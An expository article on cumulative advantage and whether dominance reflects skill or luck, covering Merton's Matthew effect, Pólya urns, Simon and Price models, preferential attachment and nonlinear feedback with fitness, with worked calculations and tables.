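# Cumulative advantage: whether dominance reflects skill or luck

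## What cumulative advantage is, and what skill and luck mean here

Cumulative advantage is a process in which the chance or rate of further gain rises with what a competitor already has. A well-known scientist's next paper gets more attention than an unknown scientist's, and a widely used product attracts new users more easily than an obscure one. Other names for it are preferential attachment, increasing returns and "the rich get richer".

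When one competitor ends far ahead in such a process, it may have been better all along, or it may have had a lucky early advantage that then grew. The two cases look similar from outside because either way the winner has a long record of winning. Most real cases probably involve both skill and luck, so it is more useful to ask how large an edge in ability has to be before it decides the outcome, and how far early chance can override it.

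### Merton's Matthew effect

The classic statement of cumulative advantage in the sociology of science is Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable contributions. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more, and those who do not have lose even what they have.

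The word "comparable" matters because if famous scientists simply did better work, their extra recognition would be deserved. Merton therefore concentrated on two situations that hold the work roughly constant: papers by co-authors of unequal rank, and discoveries that several people made independently. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) added another case. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published a pair of papers back to back in one journal issue, alternated the order of their names, and regarded both papers as fully joint work. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin as senior author about 525 times and the one with Hubby as senior author about 310 times. Lewontin was already well known to the papers' audience of population geneticists. The comparison is imperfect because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying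 it, and readers may have had more use for the results.

The laureates' testimony has a similar limit. Merton pointed out that they had no grievance to air because they had benefited from the pattern, but interviews cannot show how much credit moves from obscure scientists to famous ones.

Merton also saw this pattern in the distribution of resources, which he described with the phrase "principle of cumulative advantage". Research centres with a proven record get more money, and their prestige draws the more promising students. Six American universities produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the PhDs who later became Nobel laureates. This could reflect accumulating advantage, if better equipment and teachers turned able students into laureates, or good selection, if the six universities admitted the future laureates to begin with. Merton thought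 selection was part of the explanation. The twelve leading universities kept on their own faculties 70% of the future laureates they had trained, against 28% of their other PhDs, and he took this as a sign that they spotted talent early.

Merton's 1988 definition leaves room for both skill and luck. He wrote that initial advantages in trained capacity, position and resources bring further advantages, so that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Since trained capacity is a form of ability, the winner of such a process was not necessarily lucky.

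### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of how far such a process can amplify a chance event is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The colours stand for two competitors, and the balls for whatever they compete over. Neither colour is better than the other.

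The chance of drawing red first is 1/2. If red is drawn, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks in a row have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four.

The probability that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders of two reds and a black also have probability 1/12 each, so the three orders together have probability 1/4. Again every possible count of red balls is equally likely, and this remains true however many draws follow. When the urn holds 100 balls, red is as likely to have 1 of them, or 99, as 50. By contrast, 98 tosses of a fair coin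 will nearly always give a share of heads near a half.

Meanwhile the share settles down, since each new ball is a smaller part of the whole. At 100 balls, a single draw moves red's share by less than one percentage point. Pemantle (2007) states in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that red's share converges with probability 1 to a limit that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each run therefore settles on a fixed share, but every share is equally likely beforehand. Pemantle remarks that people from outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of this. It follows that, although the two colours compete on equal terms, the leading colour finishes with 75% on average, and in one run out of five it takes more than 90%.

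Suppose red has 60 of the urn's 100 balls. Its chance of gaining the next ball is 60%, so its expected share after the next draw is still 60%. Red's lead in balls tends to grow, but its share, on average, does not. In this urn, the feedback preserves the inequality that the early draws create.

### Ability and the strength of feedback

To ask whether the better competitor wins, the model needs a better competitor. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, use a version with two extra dials. One is fitness, *f*, a competitor's built-in ability to gain, apart from what it already holds. The fitness ratio *r* is the stronger competitor's fitness divided by the weaker's, so *r* = 1.1 is a 10% edge. The other dial is the feedback exponent, β, which sets how strongly gains depend on stake, the amount *x* that a competitor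 holds at that moment. A competitor's chance of the next gain is proportional to its fitness times its stake to the power β. For two competitors, the first one's chance is

f₁x₁^β / (f₁x₁^β + f₂x₂^β)

When β = 1 and all competitors are equally fit, the model is the ordinary urn. When β = 0, stakes have no influence and only fitness matters. When β is above 1, the feedback is superlinear, so a competitor with twice the stake has more than twice the weight in the next draw.

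Take a competitor with 4 units facing a rival with 6. Its chance of winning the next unit is:

| Feedback exponent β | If the two are equally fit | If the one behind is 10% fitter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| ½ | 44.9% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 32.8% |

The 10% edge raises the trailing competitor's chance of winning the next unit by a little over two percentage points in each row, while going from no feedback to β = 2 lowers it by nearly twenty. To have an even chance, the trailing competitor would need to be 1.5 times as fit as its rival at β = 1, and 2.25 times as fit at β = 2. A modest edge falls short of these ratios at any single step, but it applies at every step, and whether it adds up to a win depends heavily on β.

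The model also treats fitness as fixed, and I doubt that it is in many careers. Of 55 American laureates in Merton's account, 34 had worked as young scientists under earlier Nobel prize winners, and they described learning there to recognise an important problem, so a good position had turned into an ability. Anyone applying the formula to these careers would have to decide, without guidance from the formula, whether the apprenticeship counts as higher fitness or as a larger starting stake.

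### Three questions that run together

"Does the better competitor win?" can be a question about whether the better competitor leads in the end, how long it takes to get ahead for good, or how large the winner's share is compared with its edge. These measures can lead to completely different conclusions.

In *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014) measure the length of a contest by its last tie, after which one side leads forever. They argue that earlier theory's guarantee of eventual victory has little practical value if it doesn't specify when, because under linear feedback a slightly fitter competitor can be certain to win eventually and still trail for an extremely long time.

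In a variant of the equal urn, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. Pemantle explains that red's share now converges to exactly one half, with certainty, so the effect of early luck eventually disappears. But the expected distance from one half shrinks in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −2/1001. Halving that distance takes more than 10^150 times as many draws, so for any human purpose the early luck is permanent.

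The size of the win is a separate matter. The economist Sherwin Rosen observed in 1981 that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, although most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them (quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*). Luck plays no part in this kind of explanation. As Salganik, Dodds and Watts point out in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), it treats quality as known and success as a fixed function of quality, with small differences in quality matched by larger differences in success. The best performer therefore always wins, by a margin much larger than the difference in ability.

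A limited number of places can also produce lopsided results among people of similar talent. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for equally talented people who never got in, including Descartes, Molière and Proust. He attributed their exclusion partly to bad judgment but mostly to the fixed number of seats. So a lopsided result is poor evidence of a large difference in skill, though it isn't evidence against skill either.

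### Skill, quality and luck

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) define skill as a combination of stable, intrinsic attributes, and luck as randomness independent of those attributes. Their definition of skill is deliberately very broad, covering quality, appeal and potential, and they acknowledge that skill generally can't be observed directly.

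Experiments on choice need a measurable definition of quality. Salganik and colleagues, who ran an artificial music market in several parallel copies, defined a song's quality as its popularity among people who chose without seeing what others had chosen. This is a sensible measure, but it measures taste, so it depends on who the listeners are, and a band that plays better than all its rivals might score badly. If the highest-quality songs win in such an experiment, the crowd has chosen what its members would have chosen separately, but this doesn't show that the most capable musicians won.

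Luck is the variation in results that remains when the same contest is rerun with the same competitors, abilities and starting stakes. By this definition, a head start is part of the starting stakes and not luck, even if the competitor did nothing to earn it, because it would be the same in every rerun.

To quantify this idea, Martin and colleagues take the variance in success among competitors of the same skill, average it over all skill levels, and divide by the total variance in success. The result, *F*, is near 0 when skill accounts for almost all of the variance and near 1 when it accounts for almost none. The difference 1 − *F* is R², the fraction of variance that a perfect measure of skill would explain.

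In real data, the variance a model leaves unexplained is partly luck and partly ignorance. Their best model of how widely posts spread on Twitter explained 48% of the variance, and some of the other 52% may come from attributes they failed to measure. So they also simulated a network of 7 million users and ran each identical start 1,000 times, so that any difference between runs had to be luck. When all posts had the same built-in tendency to spread, full knowledge of the starting conditions explained about 93% of the variance. When that tendency varied by 15% around a low average, the figure dropped to 60%. Larger differences in skill made outcomes harder to predict, probably because the more contagious posts produce bigger and far more erratic cascades.

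Outside simulations and experiments, we can observe only one run, which may not be enough to tell whether early luck produced the result. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Pemantle applies to the equal urn, implies that the draws in a run whose limit is *p* behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin that lands red with probability *p*. If 80% of 10,000 draws are red, red may have had a built-in 80% chance on every draw, with no feedback, or the colours may have been equal and red did well in the first dozen draws. If every built-in chance was equally likely beforehand, no statistical test on that sequence can distinguish these explanations. A rerun could, because the biased coin would give about 80% red again, while the urn, restarted with one ball of each colour, could settle at any proportion of red.

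## Models in which equals end up very unequal

The equal urn has the same two competitors throughout, but in science, business and most other fields newcomers keep arriving. A model that combines newcomers with the urn's feedback produces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few members are far larger than the typical one, even if all the members are otherwise identical. Researchers have arrived at some version of this model at least four times since 1925, for different subjects.

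### Species, words and citations

The statistician Udny Yule built the earliest version in 1925 to explain why most genera of flowering plants contain few species and a handful contain very many. The physicist M. E. J. Newman simplifies it in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2005). In his version, species never die out and each is equally likely to split in two, so a genus with ten species gains new ones at ten times the rate of a genus with one. Occasionally a new species is different enough to found its own genus. If *m* species join existing genera for every one that founds a new genus, then for large *k* the number of genera with *k* species follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^−(2 + 1/m).

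Flowering plants average about three species per genus, which makes *m* about 2 and the predicted exponent 2.5. Newman also gives the measured exponent as 2.5, but he thinks the match is probably a coincidence, because real species go extinct. *Re-inventing Willis*, a later treatment of Yule's process, puts the exponent for the plant data at around 1.5. Yule's original rule, in which each genus (not each species) founds new genera at a constant rate, can also produce 1.5. Since this family of models can fit either exponent, fitting one of them doesn't support it much.

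The economist Herbert Simon treated the mechanism as separate from biology in *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955). He pointed to five distributions with a similar shape: words by how often they occur in prose, scientists by number of papers, cities by population, incomes by size, and genera by number of species. He conjectured that if these had anything in common, it could only be the probability mechanism behind them. As a precedent, he noted that one urn scheme describes both horse-kicks suffered by German soldiers and blood cells on a microscope slide, though nobody thinks the two are connected. Simon also worked on firm sizes, and *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014) discusses his 1977 book with Ijiri on the subject.

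The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to citations. If papers attracted citations strictly in proportion to those they already had, a new paper, having none, would never get any. Price solved this in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) by counting publication as the first citation. He also treated failure differently. In the Pólya urn, a black draw makes later red draws less likely, like the half of Merton's Gospel verse in which those who have little lose even that. But nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it, so in Price's version success raises the chance of further success and failure has no effect.

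Price's simplest case starts with 1,000 identical urns, each holding one red and one black ball. Someone draws from the first urn, adding a red ball after every red draw, until a black ball comes up, and then moves on to the next urn. Each red draw counts as a success. About half the urns succeed on the first draw, two thirds of those succeed on the second, three quarters of those on the third, and so on, so the expected number of urns with at least *n* successes is 1,000/(n + 1). About 500 urns therefore have no successes, about ten have 99 or more, and on average one has 999 or more.

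### Simon's power law, step by step

Simon's process starts with a single unit, and every step adds one more. With probability α, the new unit starts a new item of size 1. Otherwise it joins the item of a randomly chosen existing unit, so an item of size *k* is *k* times as likely to grow as an item of size 1. For word frequencies, an item is a distinct word and its size is the number of times the word has occurred.

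After *t* steps there are *t* units and about α*t* items. Let p_k be the fraction of items of size *k*, and suppose these fractions have stopped changing. Then there are αt·p_k items of size *k*. Together they hold a share αk·p_k of all the units, so the chance that the next unit goes to one of them is (1 − α)αk·p_k.

The number of size-*k* items goes up by one whenever an item of size k − 1 grows, and down by one whenever an item of size *k* grows. If the fractions are constant, the number must rise by α·p_k per step on average. Therefore, for *k* of 2 or more,

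α·p_k = (1 − α)α(k − 1)·p_(k−1) − (1 − α)αk·p_k

Dividing by α(1 − α) and collecting terms gives

p_k / p_(k−1) = (k − 1) / (k + 1/(1 − α))

When *k* is large, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − [1 + 1/(1 − α)]/k. In a power law with exponent γ, the ratio of one term to the term before it is approximately 1 − γ/k. The two match if

γ = 1 + 1/(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.11, so items of size 1,000 are about 130 times rarer than items of size 100. The same calculation for the smallest items gives p_1 = 1/(2 − α), so 53% of items still have only the single unit they began with, although the average size is 10. Items with 100 or more units make up about 0.6% of all items but hold about 63% of all units.

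Simon's formula is correct for the tail but underestimates the size of the first item by a factor of about 1/α, or tenfold when α = 0.1, as Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016) showed in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*. Every new unit has to be a copy of the first until another item appears, which takes about ten steps on average at that value of α. By Dodds and colleagues' formula, the first item still holds about a quarter of all units after a million steps, and the second about 3%.

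Dodds and colleagues looked for this pattern in citations to papers on "scale-free networks". They compared the paper that introduced the term with 692 later papers that had it in their titles. The slope of the later papers' citation counts gave an α of about 0.11, and therefore a first-mover factor of about 9.5. The founding paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend implied. The match is close, but it comes from a single field, chosen because it seemed likely to fit. The founding paper also contributed the idea that the other papers build on, so its lead could instead reflect exceptional quality.

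### Why older nodes have more links

The founding paper in that comparison was Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). They came to the mechanism independently and applied it to networks, such as web pages joined by links or actors joined by appearing in the same film. At each step, a new member of the network, or node, arrives with *m* links and attaches them to existing nodes, choosing each node with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. Barabási and Albert called this preferential attachment.

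After *t* steps, the network has *mt* links and therefore 2*mt* link ends. A node with *k* links owns a share k/(2mt) of the ends. It can expect to gain *m* times that share at the next step, so

dk/dt = k/(2t)

In percentage terms, *k* grows half as fast as *t*. A node that entered at step t_i with *m* links therefore has, on average,

k = m√(t/t_i)

If two nodes are identical except that one entered at step 100 and the other at step 10,000, the older node has on average √(10,000/100) = 10 times as many links. If each newcomer brings one link, after a million steps the older node averages 100 links and the younger 10. The ratio stays at ten as the network grows, but the gap in links keeps widening.

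The distribution of sizes follows from the same rule. A node has more than *k* links only if it entered before step m²t/k². Since nodes enter at a steady rate, the fraction of nodes with more than *k* links is m²/k², which corresponds to a power law with exponent 3. Simon's formula also gives 3 when α = ½, which is the right value here because half of all new link ends belong to newcomers.

Barabási and Albert also removed growth and preferential attachment from the model in turn. If the number of nodes is fixed from the start and only links are added, every node eventually has a link to every other. If new nodes are added but link to existing ones at random, the power law disappears and nodes with very many links become extremely rare. *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, by Barabási, Albert and Jeong, also works out the case of random linking, which helps to separate the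 effect of age from that of feedback. An older node still gets more links because it has been available for longer, but the number grows only with the logarithm of t/t_i. In the example above, the two nodes would have about 10.2 and 5.6 links, so age alone gives the older node less than a twofold lead, compared with a tenfold lead under preferential attachment.

Under the rerun definition of luck, an early entry date counts as a head start, and luck is the variation around the average, which is large. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz derived the full distribution of links for nodes of a given age, when each new node adds one link, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000). Among nodes of an age that averages 100 links, about one in ten ends with ten or fewer and another one in ten with 230 or more, although all of them have the same ability and entered at the same time. If the nodes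 that entered at steps 100 and 10,000 gain links independently, the younger one has more links after a million steps about one time in twelve.

Simon's process is also erratic. Dodds and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with α = 0.01. An item's median rank matched its order of arrival, but from about the tenth arrival onwards, 95% of an item's final ranks fell within a range spanning a factor of about a hundred. They also found that a newcomer's expected wait for its first gain is infinite if it starts with one unit but finite if it starts with two, so even a tiny difference in starting size can matter a great deal.

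### How the strength of feedback changes the shape

All of these models have linear feedback, β = 1. Krapivsky and colleagues let β vary in a network where every node is equally fit and each newcomer adds one link. The last column below, derived from their formulas, shows roughly how many times larger the largest node becomes when the network grows from 1 million nodes to 100 million.

| Feedback exponent β | Shape of the distribution | Growth of the leader |
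|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential: very large nodes are extremely rare | 1.3 times |
| ½ | Stretched exponential: a longer tail, but thinner than any power law | 1.8 times |
| 1 | Power law with exponent 3 | 10 times |
| Above 1 | One node has links to nearly all the others | 100 times |

With sublinear feedback, the leader's number of links hardly grows as the network expands. With linear feedback it grows a good deal, but more slowly than the network, so the leader's share of all links falls towards zero. Inequality between nodes is extreme, but no node dominates the network. With superlinear feedback, the leader keeps nearly all the links. When β is above 2, one node eventually wins every new link, and there is a positive probability that the first node wins every link from the start. For β = 3, Krapivsky and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 27%.

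The rate at which newcomers arrive also matters. Feedback in Simon's process is linear, and with α = 0.1 the first item's share falls so slowly that it is still about 13% after a billion steps.

Small changes in β near 1 therefore fundamentally change the long-run outcome, but they are hard to detect in data. Krapivsky and colleagues found that for nodes with up to 1,000 links, the distributions for β between about 0.8 and 1 look much alike. They checked their formulas against 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum was consistent with both sublinear feedback at β ≈ 0.86 and linear feedback with a power-law exponent of about 2.5.

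### The same inequality without feedback

These models prove that extreme inequality can arise without any difference in skill. But unequal competitors can produce the same distribution, so the models don't show that the competitors in any real field were equal.

Suppose the 1,000 identical urns in Price's model are replaced with 1,000 players who differ in ability. Each player has a chance *p* of success, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the players, and plays until the first failure. A player's chance never changes, so there is no feedback. A player with chance *p* gets at least *n* successes with probability pⁿ, and the average of pⁿ over all players is 1/(n + 1), the same formula as for the urns. Again about 500 players score nothing and about ten score 99 or more, but this time the high scorers are mostly the most able players. Because the two processes produce the same distribution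 of scores, it is impossible to tell from the final scores alone which process produced them.

*Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* recounts that the mathematician William Feller raised this problem for another distribution, the negative binomial. Greenwood and Yule had derived it by assuming that individuals differ, and Pólya and Eggenberger by assuming "contagion", in which each event makes the next more likely. Someone who finds a negative binomial in data therefore can't tell which process produced it.

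Predicting how citations depend on publication order is a harder test of a model than matching their overall distribution. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, set the two parameters of a generalised version of Price's model by fitting it to the distribution of citations among 2,407 papers on network theory. Without adjusting them further, he used the model to predict how average citations would depend on order of publication. The predictions were close to the actual averages, which were 101 citations for the first 10% of papers, 26 for the next 10% and 0.08 for the latest 10%. Newman's explanation is that authors have to cite something, and the earliest papers are at first "the only game in town".

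This is reasonable evidence that early publication brings a large advantage in some fields. It is weaker evidence that content is irrelevant, since the papers that start a field may also tend to be important. Newman found no first-mover effect among papers on neural stem cells in adult animals, probably because they belonged to a larger field that already existed, and he notes that Adamic and Huberman had looked for one in web data without success. Even in network theory, many more late papers became highly cited than a model of identical papers predicts. Differences in quality could explain this, which is why later models let nodes differ in fitness.

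## Two unequal competitors: when the better one wins and how long it takes

The effect of fitness is easiest to see with two competitors who start at the same time and face no newcomers. A 10% edge in fitness can make the better competitor certain to win or leave the contest close to a coin toss, depending on the feedback exponent β and the starting stakes.

Jiang and colleagues (2016) collect proofs that when β is 1 or less, the fitter competitor eventually takes a permanent lead with probability 1, even if it starts far behind. When β is above 1, either competitor can win, and the winner ends up with a monopoly, gaining every unit after some point.

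When competitors are equally fit, there is a second dividing line at β = ½. Khanin and Khanin found it while modelling neuron growth, according to *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*. Up to β = ½, equal competitors trade the lead forever. Between ½ and 1, one eventually leads for good, though both keep gaining, and above 1 there is a monopoly. So when feedback is weak, equal competitors keep trading the lead, but even a tiny advantage in fitness makes the fitter one certain to win.

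### How far ahead the fitter side finishes

When β is below 1, the two sides' long-run shares depend only on fitness and β, and the starting stakes drop out. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, derive the formula: the fitter side ends with r^(1/(1 − β)) times as much as its rival. For a 10% edge this gives:

| Feedback exponent β | Fitter side's long-run share |
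|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% |
| ½ | 54.8% |
| 0.8 | 61.7% |
| 0.9 | 72.2% |
| 1 | tends to 100% |

In this range, feedback amplifies skill. The better competitor always wins, and stronger feedback widens its margin. That margin is very sensitive to β. Krapivsky and colleagues could hardly distinguish a β of 0.8 from a β of 1 in citation data, yet in a two-way contest a β of 0.8 would leave the weaker competitor with 38% of the total, while a β of 1 would leave it with almost nothing.

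These are limits, however, and at β = 1 they are approached extremely slowly. If both sides start with one unit and one has a 10% edge, the weaker side typically still has more than a quarter of a million units when the fitter side reaches a million.

### The contest as a race between two clocks

A construction credited to the mathematician Herman Rubin makes the timing easier to work out. Each side has its own clock, which rings when that side gains a unit. A side with fitness *f* and *k* units waits a random time for its next gain, on average 1/(f·k^β). The waits are exponentially distributed, so a side's chance of gaining in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The order in which the clocks ring has exactly the same probabilities as the order of gains in the urn, but the clocks run independently, so one side's gains don't affect how long the other waits.

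Janson (2025), in *A note on Pólya urns*, analyses an urn where every ball is equally likely to be drawn, but one colour gains more new balls when drawn than the other does. The share of the colour that gains more tends to 1, although the other may lead at first. In continuous time, the number of balls of each colour grows exponentially, multiplied by a lasting random factor that reflects the colour's early luck.

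The same reasoning gives the odds for linear feedback with r = 1.1 and one unit each. When the weaker side has reached an average size of *n*, its actual size is about n × L₂, and the fitter side's is about n^1.1 × L₁. Here L₁ and L₂ are the two luck factors, which are independent and exponentially distributed with average 1. The weaker side leads if L₂ is more than n^0.1 times L₁, and the probability of this is

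1/(1 + n^0.1)

Skill therefore contributes a factor of n^0.1, which is about 2 when *n* is a thousand and 4 when it is a million. The weaker side is still ahead about a third of the time at a thousand, a fifth at a million, and a ninth at a billion.

Without feedback, the fitter side wins each unit with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. After 1,000 rounds it leads by an average of 48 units, with a standard deviation of 32, so the weaker side is level or ahead about 7% of the time. After 10,000 rounds, that probability is about one in a million.

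The table lists these odds alongside calculations for two other values of β. It shows roughly how often the weaker side leads when its rival has a 10% edge and both start with one unit.

| Units gained so far | β = 0 | β = ½ | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3 | 9 in 20 |
| About 1,000,000 | practically never | practically never | 1 in 5 | 9 in 20 |

### How long the contest stays open

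A contest is still open if the two competitors will tie again. Without feedback, the chance of another tie falls exponentially with the number of rounds. If one competitor has a 10% edge and they start level, that chance is about 13% after 1,000 rounds, 3% after 2,000 and two in a million after 10,000.

With linear feedback, the chance falls only as a power of time. In their 2014 paper, Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of a tie at or after step *t* falls in proportion to t^(−a), where the exponent *a* lies between

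(r − 1)(x − 1/r) and (r − 1)x

and *x* is the fitter side's starting stake. For r = 1.1 and x = 1, the exponent is between 0.009 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, which is the value that the clock calculation implies, halving the chance of another tie takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many steps.

A larger starting stake greatly helps the fitter side here, because each starting unit founds its own line of descendants, and the fitter side stays behind for very long only if nearly all its lines have poor early luck. With ten units, the exponent is between 0.91 and 1, so it takes only about twice as many steps to halve the chance that the contest is still going. The rival's starting stake affects how likely a long contest is, but not the exponent. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average duration is infinite. With a 10% edge, the average is finite only if the fitter side starts with at least 11 units.

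When feedback is weaker than linear (β below 1), the contest is much shorter. Jiang and colleagues' 2016 paper shows that the logarithm of the chance that the contest lasts beyond time t falls at least in proportion to t^(1 − β), so the chance drops faster than any power of t. Even feedback slightly weaker than linear therefore makes very long contests much rarer, although at β = 0.9 the difference may take a long time to appear.

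### The "struggle of the fittest"

Under linear feedback, giving one competitor a small edge makes very long contests more likely. Without feedback, an edge shortens the contest, because equals trade the lead forever. For equals under linear feedback, the chance of a tie at or after step *t* falls as t^(−1/2), whatever the starting stakes. With a 1% edge and one unit each, it falls no faster than t^(−0.01). Jiang and colleagues call this lengthening the "struggle of the fittest", and it occurs whenever *r* is below 1 + 1/(2x).

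A contest between equals is often decided early, when one side gets a lucky lead and keeps it. If the side behind is slightly fitter, the same lucky lead occurs nearly as often, but it can't last. The fitter side takes a very long time to catch up, so the last tie comes very late. Jiang and colleagues use the phrase "delusion of the weakest" for the side with the temporary lead.

Simulations illustrate this by using the same sequence of random numbers for several values of *r*, with each side starting from one unit. When the two sides are equally fit, side Y wins quickly. When side X is 10% fitter, it trails for a long time and takes the lead only after 69,426 steps. When X is 20% or 50% fitter, it wins quickly. The step count is specific to this random sequence, but the results show that a small difference in fitness can determine whether X loses, wins slowly or wins quickly.

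In a long contest between unequal competitors, the weaker side is ahead most of the time, and ties are rare. If the two start level, the chance of *n* or more ties is at most (2/(r + 1))^(n − 1), however strong the feedback is. With a 10% edge (r = 1.1), the chance of 100 or more ties is below 1%, even if the contest lasts for millions of steps. By the time the fitter side catches up, both sides have large stakes, so another gain or two barely changes the feedback, and near the tie the contest behaves as if there were no feedback. The fitter side then usually pulls away after a few more ties.

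A long unbroken lead is therefore weaker evidence of superiority than it seems, because a slightly worse competitor that had not yet lost its early advantage would have the same record.

### Superlinear feedback: a race with a finish

The clocks also explain why β = 1 is the dividing line. Under linear feedback, the average waits for a side with fitness 1 are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These add up to infinity, so neither side can gain infinitely many units in a finite time, and a 10% faster clock eventually outweighs the early accidents, however large they are. With β = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so a side can gain infinitely many units in a finite time. The first side to do so wins, because from some point on, all its gains come before the other side's next one.

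*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends this criterion to feedback that varies at random, where a monopoly occurs exactly when the waiting times have a finite sum.

To find the fitter side's chance of winning, we need the distribution of the finishing times. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, quote a general formula. For β = 2, fitness 1 and a start from one unit, it implies that the chance of not having finished by time *t* is 2(e^(−t) − e^(−4t) + e^(−9t) − …). Averaging this over the fitter side's random finishing time gives the probability that the fitter side finishes first:

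2 Σ (−1)^(k−1) · (πk/√r) / sinh(πk/√r), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. These are the resulting odds, again as worked calculations:

| Fitness ratio r | Fitter side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 1.1 | 54.5% |
| 1.5 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 97.5% |

A competitor with twice its rival's fitness loses one contest in five, and the loss is permanent.

Who wins and how long it takes depend mostly on who gains the first unit and when. The wait for that unit makes up 61% of a side's average finishing time and 92% of the variance in that time. With a 10% edge, the fitter side gets the first unit 52.4% of the time and then wins 91% of the time. But if the weaker side gets the first unit, it wins 85% of the time. The fitter side's overall chance of winning is therefore 54.5%, only about two percentage points above its chance on a single draw.

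As feedback gets stronger, the fitter side's chance of winning moves closer to its chance of getting the first new unit. By approximate calculation, if both sides start with one unit, a competitor with a 10% edge wins about three quarters of contests at β = 1.1 and 57% at β = 1.5. If β is very large, whoever gets the first new unit gets nearly everything, and the fitter side's chance is 52.4%. That chance rises to certainty as β falls to 1, so it does not drop suddenly at β = 1, even though the mathematical boundary there is sharp.

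Monopoly can also come slowly. The chance of a tie at or after step *t* falls in proportion to t^(1 − β), and this exponent does not depend on the fitness ratio or the starting stakes. Gottfried and Großkinsky show that the chance of the loser's final holding exceeding a given size falls with the same exponent. At β = 2, a loser is about a tenth as likely to end with more than 10,000 units as with more than 1,000, and the loser's average final holding is infinite. Losers are most likely to collect a large number of units when feedback is only just strong enough to produce a monopoly. A rival's continued gains in customers therefore do not prove that the market will stay divided.

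In the 2016 simulations, contests won by the fitter side sometimes took a very long time to settle, while those won by the weaker side were nearly always settled early. To win, the weaker side has to get lucky while both sides have still accumulated little.

### What the starting stakes change

All the odds calculated so far assume that each competitor starts with one unit, which gives luck its greatest influence. When each starts with more, every unit begins a separate line of growth, and a competitor's good and bad early luck tend to cancel out across its lines.

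Suppose feedback is linear, *r* is again 1.1, and both sides start with ten units. After the weaker side has grown a thousandfold on average, it is ahead about 6% or 7% of the time, compared with a third of the time when each side starts with one unit. When each starts with 100 units, the weaker side is ahead about one time in a million.

The same thing happens at β = 2, where the outcome is final:

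| Starting stake of each side | Side with a 10% edge wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% |

This also explains why the weaker side has to win early under superlinear feedback. If the two are tied at 100 units each, the weaker side has already lost most of its chance of winning.

So strong feedback by itself does not make the outcome random. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that when the starting stakes are large, the winner is almost certainly the side with the larger value of

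fitness × stake^(β − 1)

The rule follows from the average time each side needs to finish the race, which from a large stake *x* is approximately 1/[(β − 1) · f · x^(β − 1)]. The side with the larger f · x^(β − 1) therefore finishes sooner on average. At β = 2, the standard deviation of that time is about 1/√(3x) of its average, or 6% at 100 units and 0.6% at 10,000. When this spread is small compared with the gap between the two averages, chance has almost no effect on who wins.

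At β = 2, the side with the larger product of fitness and stake is favored. A side that is 10% fitter is therefore favored when the stakes are equal, but a 10% larger stake for its rival exactly cancels that advantage. With 1,000 units, the fitter side has an even chance against a rival with 1,100, but wins only about once in 4,000 contests against a rival with 1,200.

The head start that cancels a given edge depends on β:

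| Feedback exponent β | Larger stake that cancels a 10% edge |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 159% larger |
| 1.5 | 21% larger |
| 2 | 10% larger |
| 3 | 5% larger |

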